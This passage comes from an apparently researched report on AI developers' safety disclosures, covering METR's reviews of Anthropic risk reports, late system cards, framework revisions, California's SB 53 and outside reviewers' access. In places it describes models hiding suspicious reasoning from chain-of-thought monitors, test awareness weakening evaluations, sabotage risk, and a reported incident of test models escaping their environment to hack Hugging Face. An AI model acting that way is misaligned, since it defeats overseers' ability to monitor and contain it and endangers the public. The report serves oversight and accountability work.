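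METR's more serious objections were to the reasoning. It rated these issues significant:

- The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds.
- METR's own randomised trials on developer productivity had made it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately. It was especially doubtful that they could predict the best performance of a model they had barely used.
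- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would become automated earlier than other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely to be correct, but wanted evidence for it.
- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, AI progress could still become much faster.

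METR thought the selective follow-up could have biased the result, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard and rated the issue minor, a less alarming view than thezvi's suspicion. But METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, so, like readers of the card, it had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the five people said.

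### Agreement for other reasons

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it did not think the Risk Report had shown this. With Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Unpublished material, such as examples of the model's mistakes and data on progress across many benchmarks, helped, but METR still needed evidence from elsewhere.

It found this in its own tests of the model and in the months of public use since the release, during which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about what customers were doing with the model, but weaker evidence about research inside an AI company, which might not announce that it had automated its own work. Much of this evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide, so METR's agreement in May shows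 that Anthropic was probably right, but not that it had good enough grounds at the time.

METR found no "critical" issues, meaning none severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. But it added that, without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't supplied enough. METR agreed with four of the five claims it assessed. It was uncertain about the fifth, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low.

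On 8 May, METR published two versions of the review. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it drops both objections and finds no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report along these lines, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did. METR recommends the original version. Someone who read only the updated one could miss that METR had considered the published sentence inaccurate.

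For future surveys, METR recommended including an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a better description of how long respondents had used the model and with what access. It suggested that Anthropic also report other signs that might give earlier warning, such as its gains in algorithmic efficiency and its spending on inputs to AI research.

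### How much sixteen answers can show

Suppose all 16 employees thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They would all choose "unlikely", which covers any probability under 50%. They would also choose it if they all thought the chance was 0.1%. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases, although the first would be alarming and the second would be a strong argument for ruling out the threshold.

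Asking more people the same question would not help with this, because a thousand answers of "under 50%" would leave the same range. A larger sample would instead reduce uncertainty about how well the 16 represent the rest of the staff. If a share *p* of all technical staff thought the model met the threshold, the chance that 16 people picked at random would include none of them is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So even with no dissent in the sample, up to about 17% of the staff could disagree, at 95% confidence.

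With fifteen clear answers and one missing, the limit rises only to about 18%, so the miscount made little difference to the statistics. It matters mainly as a sign of how reliable the summary was. Anthropic's decision to count the answers as they stood after the follow-up made a much larger difference. At first, 5 of the 16 people surveyed chose one of the two higher answers, which means the share among all staff could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

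These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes a random sample, and Anthropic instead chose people to get a mixture of jobs. That may give a fairer picture than a random draw of so few people.

Even a perfect survey would measure only what the staff believe. Anthropic would need about 300 respondents and no dissenters to lower the upper limit on dissent among staff from 17% to 1%. That result would show that almost everyone at the company thought the model fell short, but the chance that the model was capable could still be higher than 1%, because colleagues use the same tools, hear the same opinions and can make the same mistake. If none of them had tried the experimental scaffold, for example, their agreement would be weak evidence of what the model could do with it.

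METR considered the survey's small sample a minor issue. It saw two significant issues: the answers were coarse, and people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

### What outsiders could see

Anyone who read the system card closely could see some of these problems, but others came out only because Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and answered its questions.

| Fact about the survey | Where it was public before METR's review |
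|---|---|
| The question asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely | System card and Risk Report |
| Five of the 16 first answered that it was likely or already possible | System card |
| Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers | System card |
| Anthropic had set no rule for how many yes answers would count | System card |
| Some of the use was of earlier versions of the model | Risk Report |
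| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Nowhere |
| The improvements to scaffolding and tools had to be "modest" | Nowhere |
| The form's title, opening statement and table label | Nowhere |
| One of the five never directly answered the question | Nowhere |

An outsider could find the most damaging weakness without special access. Thezvi objected to the 50% in February using only the card, three months before METR published the exact wording of the answer. He could also question the follow-up because Anthropic had disclosed it. If the card had contained only the sentence that later appeared in the Risk Report, he would have had no reason to ask about the five.

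Only someone who knew what the five people had said could have noticed the missing answer, because the published count was consistent with everything else in the card. Outsiders also had no way to check Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its monitoring for acceleration, but METR confirmed that they were generally consistent with the material Anthropic had shared.

### Surveys in later verdicts

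A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the same month as the Opus 4.6 judgment. In the Risk Report that followed, Anthropic replaced the threshold's reference to an entry-level researcher with the broader wording about large research teams that it later applied to Mythos 5.1. Under that wording, METR's point about acceleration is part of the threshold. But Anthropic still argued mainly that the model could not fully automate research, and the survey question about replacing one junior person remained an important part of its evidence.

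In April, Anthropic directly addressed acceleration in its judgment on Claude Mythos Preview. It relied mainly on daily experience with the model and relied less than before on a small staff survey. Employees' average estimate of their own productivity had risen from about 2.5 times with Opus 4.6 to about four times with Mythos Preview, although different people may have answered each time.

This change deals with one of METR's objections but makes the judgment harder to check. A survey has a form, a list of possible answers and a count, and METR could criticize all three once it had seen them. An impression from months of conversations gives a reviewer much less to examine. The question has also become more pressing because, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that it was seeing signs that its models'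 ability to carry out automated research was accelerating.

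## Reports that came late, changed or never appeared

METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 verdict three months after Anthropic released the model, so its criticisms could improve only later verdicts. A developer's own report has the same limitation if it comes out after the decision it explains.

### Why the date matters

Suppose Dunmore's staff start using D4 on 1 March. Partner companies get access on 1 April and the public on 1 May, and the system card comes out on 22 May. A biosecurity expert who reads the card and disagrees with its verdict can still urge Dunmore to restrict the model, but anyone who wanted to misuse it has had three weeks to do so. If Dunmore had let people download the weights, it could not withdraw the model.

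Publishing the card on 1 May would have helped customers but still been too late for the staff and the partners. Some of the dangers developers assess arise before customers get access. A model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company that built it, and a model with misaligned goals could sabotage that company's work during the same period.

A late report does not prove that the analysis was late. Dunmore may have finished its tests in April and needed three more weeks to write them up, in which case its managers had the evidence when they decided. Or it may have worked out its reasons in May, when it already knew which verdict they had to support. Outsiders cannot tell which happened unless the card gives the dates of the tests and of the decision.

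Waiting can also improve a report, since a team rushing to finish a card by launch day has less time to check it. Dunmore could avoid choosing between a late card and a hasty one by postponing the launch, but it would lose money by doing so and has very little to lose from publishing the card late.

### Late and missing reports

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use without publishing anything about its safety tests. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

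The model card published on 16 April had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that described specific tests and concluded that the model had improved significantly at hacking and in other areas but was not yet dangerous. Readers had to wait 34 days for this capability judgment. The new version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge it and other developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The developers had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing them. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a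 model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their work.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". It also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after 25 March. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed the decision to release the model.

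PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argues in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the late card breached only the spirit of the pledge. The pledge required developers to assess a model before deploying it, and Google says it did. Google would not say whether governments had taken part in the assessment, even when reporters asked, and PauseAI considers this an explicit breach. The second complaint is stronger because the pledge covers it directly and an outsider can check it by reading the card.

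OpenAI and xAI had similar gaps in 2025, and two cases from 2026 involve Anthropic.

| Model | Release or first use | Report | Promise at stake | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | 22 days later | Seoul commitments | It had tested the product rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, test details on 28 April, longer report in late June | Seoul commitments | The release was experimental; later, that it was keeping its commitments |
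| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release, and none planned | Seoul commitments | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025 | Seoul commitments | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 6 February 2026 | System card at launch, Sabotage Risk Report on 10 February | Anthropic's promise of such a report for stronger frontier models | It had said at launch that the report would follow shortly |
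| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff on 24 February 2026, some partners weeks before 7 April | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None in the public discussion of the complaint |

The cases differ in seriousness. The Sabotage Risk Report was delayed by only about four days, and Anthropic had announced the delay in advance. GPT-4.1 is the most interesting case because OpenAI did not plan to publish a report. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's account, reproduced by AllSides (2025). Nolan reports that the company gave this reason because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

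This argument is sensible in principle, since a model weaker than one the developer has already assessed adds little danger, and a long report on every minor model would waste the safety team's time. But the model has to be weaker in dangerous abilities specifically, and general benchmarks do not establish that. With little extra work, OpenAI could have published a page of biology and hacking scores for GPT-4.1 beside those for o3, which would have let readers check the claim.

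### Did Anthropic publish its discussion of Mythos Preview on time?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published the model's system card and a separate document on its misalignment risks. Critics asked whether the company's policy had required it to publish sooner. The fullest version of the complaint is a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*.

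The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, 3.0, set two conditions under which Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model in that report.
- Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then has 30 days to publish.

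The complaint about public deployment relies mainly on Anthropic's own documents. In the system card, Anthropic quotes the rule about public deployment to explain why it was publishing a discussion, and states that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. But the general public could not use the model on 7 April. Anthropic had given it to launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also said in its announcement that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". If giving the model to selected organisations counts as public deployment, the launch partners' earlier access should count too, which would make the discussion weeks late.

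The critic considers this a breach under most plausible readings. The critic also points out that the launch partners run much of the internet's infrastructure, which makes them close to the worst place to try out a model that might be misaligned.

A commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic had not publicly deployed Mythos Preview even on 7 April, so this rule did not yet apply. The commenter suggested that the paragraph in the system card might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft written when Anthropic still planned a general release. Others replied that a company should not be able to make an ambiguous promise and then rely on its narrowest meaning.

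Both sides have a reasonable reading of the phrase. But if Anthropic meant what its card implies, it would have to count the 40 organisations as the public but not the launch partners, which is the hardest position to defend. The discussion under the post includes no reply from Anthropic.

The complaint about internal use is weaker. The 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that the model is covered, and the policy sets no date for that decision. Counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model, the 30 days would have ended in late March. But if Anthropic made the decision after about 8 March, or never made it, it missed no deadline.

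Whether the model was covered depends on the word "significant". Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an analysis, which concluded that the model should have been covered because "above and beyond" already makes the comparison with earlier models. The critic was less convinced, since a small increase in a very low risk may not be significant. The analysis also quotes Anthropic's admission that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. This is a more practical reason for concern than the missed date, because if the deadline period starts only when the company recognises the risk, the rule gives no protection before then.

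Anthropic changed the wording on 2 April, in version 3.1 of the policy, so that the comparison is with models in an earlier Risk Report rather than with its public models. If the 30 days started on 24 February, they had ended by then, so the change cannot settle the dispute. The critic thought most of this mattered little for catastrophic risk, but that a company that struggles with a simple publishing checklist may also struggle with harder decisions.

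### Changes after publication

A report can also change after readers have relied on it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 begins with a changelog that lists edits on four dates between 6 February and 6 March 2026. Most are small. For example, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after improving its method for detecting cheating and finding three more cases. The entry gives both figures and the reason for the change, so readers can judge whether it matters.

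Another changelog entry concerns Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports. The card originally said that the promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February, the company changed this to the narrower "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, which anyone can look up. Without the changelog, a reader who noticed the extra word might have suspected that Anthropic was quietly narrowing its promise.

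Changes to a developer's safety framework can affect a capability judgment more than changes to the card, because the framework defines the threshold. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with every changelog, announcement or marked-up text that came with a revision, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

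A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Suppose Dunmore promises in its framework that three outside virologists will test every model, then revises this to outside testing "where appropriate". The change is announced if Dunmore states in its changelog that outside testing is now optional. It is partially announced if Dunmore states only that it has revised its approach to outside testing, and silent if Dunmore doesn't mention outside testing in the changelog.

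Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions, and xAI published no account for the other four. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 36%, partially announced 34% and did not mention 30%. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups, so it includes changes that developers partially announced.

One of the changes that was only partly announced, or not announced at all, affects judgments about AI research. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Outsiders therefore no longer have a number to compare with an estimate of the speed-up, only the word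 "substantially".

Anthropic published a full marked-up text, known as a redline, for five of its seven revisions, more than any other developer, but not for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. It explained at length why it was loosening some commitments, but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

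Zhu also found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are counted too, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes, though adding a new commitment does not necessarily make up for weakening an old one. Developers did not fully announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to conceal anything, because the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

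The main limitation is that Zhu was the only human coder. The others, which did the first pass and the reliability checks, were all Claude models, made by one of the developers under study. The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but much less well on whether a change was announced or partially announced. The total also depends on how finely a document is divided. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure dropped from 64% to 49%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the wider finding that changelogs omit a good deal does not depend on them.

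Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework with altered text under the same address or version label. Two of those replacements were material. Zhu didn't examine system cards, so nobody knows how many undisclosed edits they contain. Outsiders could check them the same way if they kept copies.

### What companies promise to publish

Developers also state in their safety frameworks what they will tell the public about their tests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Scores for sharing evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, and Anthropic again scored highest.

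OpenAI made the promise most relevant to capability judgments. For "major deployments", it committed to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluation results for each risk, and its reasoning for the decision to deploy. Stein-Perlman found this reasoning missing from OpenAI's biology verdict on o3. Microsoft promised to publish a model's capabilities and risk classification. In its framework, Google DeepMind said only that it aims to inform governments about models that reach a threshold and pose a material risk to public safety. It did not commit to publishing evaluation results, so anyone who complains about a late Google card must cite the Seoul pledge or another outside agreement.

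A good score reflects what a company has written down, and its practice may be better or worse. xAI scored 75% for promising to disclose risks, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had published no safety report for Grok 4 more than a month after release, according to TIME. Companies can also weaken their promises quickly. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 framework with the August version and found that xAI had replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted documents.

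### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice.

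| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report about a new model | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| When | Before or at release | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
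| Whether it must include the reasoning | Not expressly | Yes: why the risks are acceptable, and when that argument would no longer hold |
| What happens when the framework changes | The developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The developer sends the update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |

Californian law therefore gives the public results with little reasoning, while the EU Code sends the reasoning mostly to a regulator. The Code's requirement closely resembles the one in STREAM that developers state what would have changed their verdict. It could make the AI Office much better informed than any reader of a system card, but outsiders will benefit only if the office acts on what it learns or the developer publishes that reasoning.

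Had SB 53 been in force, it would also have applied to the late cards of 2025, since its deadline is the model's release. Calling a model "experimental" would have been a poor reason to delay its card when millions of people were using it. The law requires less disclosure before release. Large developers must periodically send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they need not publish it. They may also redact public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

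New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee the developers and publish its own reports.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise to publish reasoning could become enforceable in California. The same rule gives companies a motive to promise less. Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far, since 78% of changes weakened a commitment in revisions before the law took effect and 72% did afterwards. Developers also did not become more open about their changes, failing to fully announce 60% of them before the law and 67% after. But a handful of revisions is too few to show the law's effect.

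Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing when a developer changes its framework. A justification explains why the developer revised the document, and a changelog can describe the revision in general terms. A developer can therefore comply with both sets of rules without listing the individual commitments it changed, and readers have to find them on their own.

### Alleged breaches in California

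The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that this rating obliged OpenAI to apply special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that it had not done so. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

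OpenAI said the watchdog had misread its framework. It argued that the safeguards apply only if a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

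The dispute rests on OpenAI's judgment of the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on proxy tests, which internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project countered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. If OpenAI's reading of its framework is right, whether it obeyed the law depends on whether its judgment was sound. To decide that, a court or regulator would need the proxy results and the experts' reasons for trusting them.

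California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding on the complaint appears to have become public.

California later sued OpenAI over an attack in July 2026, when models the company was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in September and said the department was also monitoring whether the industry complied with Californian law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the complaint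 alleges deceptive safety claims.

The attorney general alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If he is right, the harm came from how OpenAI chose to run the tests, and a system card published on release day would have been too late to warn anyone. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents.

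## Outside reviewers and the access they are given

Developers let some outsiders see more than the law requires developers to publish. Reviewers with private access can read passages missing from the public system card, question staff and sometimes test the model, while other reviewers have only the public card. What a review can establish depends on the reviewer's access and on who controlled what the reviewer published.

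Suppose three groups examine Dunmore's verdict on D4. A university group reads the card and criticises the reasoning. A nonprofit sees Dunmore's full internal argument, including the parts Dunmore plans to black out, and can ask the staff about it. A research institute gets D4 without its safeguards, chooses its own tests and reaches its own verdict. If the card gives a wrong figure that fits with everything else in it, the university group will probably miss it, but the nonprofit may notice. If Dunmore never thought of some kind of attack, the nonprofit may overlook it too, because it starts from Dunmore's argument. The institute works from its own list of dangers, so it has a better chance of catching the omission.

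### Working from the public card

In September 2026, outside researchers used only public evidence to review Anthropic's decision to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new chemical or biological weapon, but were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

Anthropic relied mostly on what experts saw when they worked with the model. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Three people are too few to show what chemists in general would conclude. If 30% of qualified chemists would judge a model dangerous, a random group of three would include no one with that view about 34% of the time. With ten chemists, this would happen about 3% of the time. The reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit more experts, but they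 also doubted that slow, subjective trials could keep up with faster releases. The newest automated test for CB-2 they knew of dated from May.

That test involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the reviewers suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power for it. Human participants had at most two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a human specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

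The reviewers' own figures give a larger gap. Two hours at $150 an hour cost $300, and three hours at $250 an hour cost $750, which is 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. Including the processor would narrow the gap, but the processor would have to cost $100 to lower the ratio from 6 to 2, and $25 to lower it from 15 to 10. Renting one processor for two hours usually costs less than either amount, so the model's disadvantage was probably greater than the reviewers claimed.

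For ruling out a capability, though, the gap in dollars matters less than whether more computing power would have raised the score. A model that got stuck after 200,000 tokens would gain nothing from a larger budget, while one that ran out halfway through a promising design might gain a lot. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with the budget or to justify the limit. They could raise this question because Anthropic had published the limits, but they couldn't answer it from the card.

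The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological evidence. For other risks, such as a model acting on its own, Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model. The reviewers wanted, at a minimum, an outside party to see all the private data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

Whether reviewers agree with the verdict also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new definition. A reviewer could therefore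 accept the verdict under the new wording but reject it under the old one. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought substitution was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario.

Thezvi also found many of the August report's claims about misalignment hard to evaluate as an outsider. He was moderately reassured, but he had to assume, as does anyone who reads only public documents, that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

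### Questioning the developer in private

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what a reviewer can do with private material. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument depended partly on the capability claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.

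On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report with the proposed redactions marked, and a shared channel for discussing it with staff. METR also received an internal critique of the report, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher threshold for autonomy.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would rely on. It asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that the company had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Ruling out a capability requires both assumptions, and a system card can't prove either. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

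To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the company's.

The written questions revealed a mistake. Anthropic's staff relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to notice bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave the suspicious parts out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Its staff had misunderstood one another about the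 training methods. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the issue in another model's system card.

METR rated most of the major claims separately for whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Separate ratings allowed METR to report in May 2026 that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but not with the company's use of the staff survey to support it.

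Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. But METR thought readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish the estimate itself, and METR could not directly verify it.

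An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising its report or answering questions. Readers got a better report as a result, but learned little about how weak Anthropic's draft had been. One remaining criticism was that Anthropic should say more clearly which evidence would have changed its conclusion if it had come out differently, which STREAM also recommends.

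METR used much the same method on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and again in METR's May review.

| Review | Private material METR considered | METR's conclusion | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report and internal critique, checklist answers, staff interview | Risk is low | The model might pursue bad goals without writing them in its reasoning |
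| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Report with five passages hidden from the public, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | The model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the tests of its intentions |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal critique, some monitoring results, material from the March review | Risk is very low | The published evidence did not establish this |

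METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but in 2026 it relied partly on other evidence. In March, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. An outsider could have cited the public use without special access, but METR learned from the unredacted report that the argument needed that evidence.

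### Who controls publication

METR did all this work under nondisclosure agreements. In October 2025, Anthropic read METR's review before publication and changed nothing. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information but would not have to approve METR's conclusions.

The terms for the May 2026 review were stricter. Anthropic could require redactions, which METR could then disclose, and could also veto the whole review. It used neither power. METR said the veto power existed because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

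An unused veto can still affect what readers learn. If a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be more favourable than the full set, even if each is honest. The May agreement reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so readers could at least have asked why a review never appeared.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. A lawyer can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications department also looks after the company's reputation, so its involvement gives readers more reason to wonder whether the text was changed. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post.

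In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Within days, Anthropic announced looser terms for METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees now have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR does not need approval to publish.

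Some material is still off limits to the six evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

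METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the middle level, evaluators see less but can still publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can contest. At the lowest level, they investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

SecureBio has the lowest level of access, although the Mythos 5.1 reviewers wanted an outside check on its subject more than on any other. They cited its published pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report as an example of the kind of check they had in mind. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, SecureBio, the outside reviewer best placed to examine the CB-2 argument, needs Anthropic's permission to make its views public.

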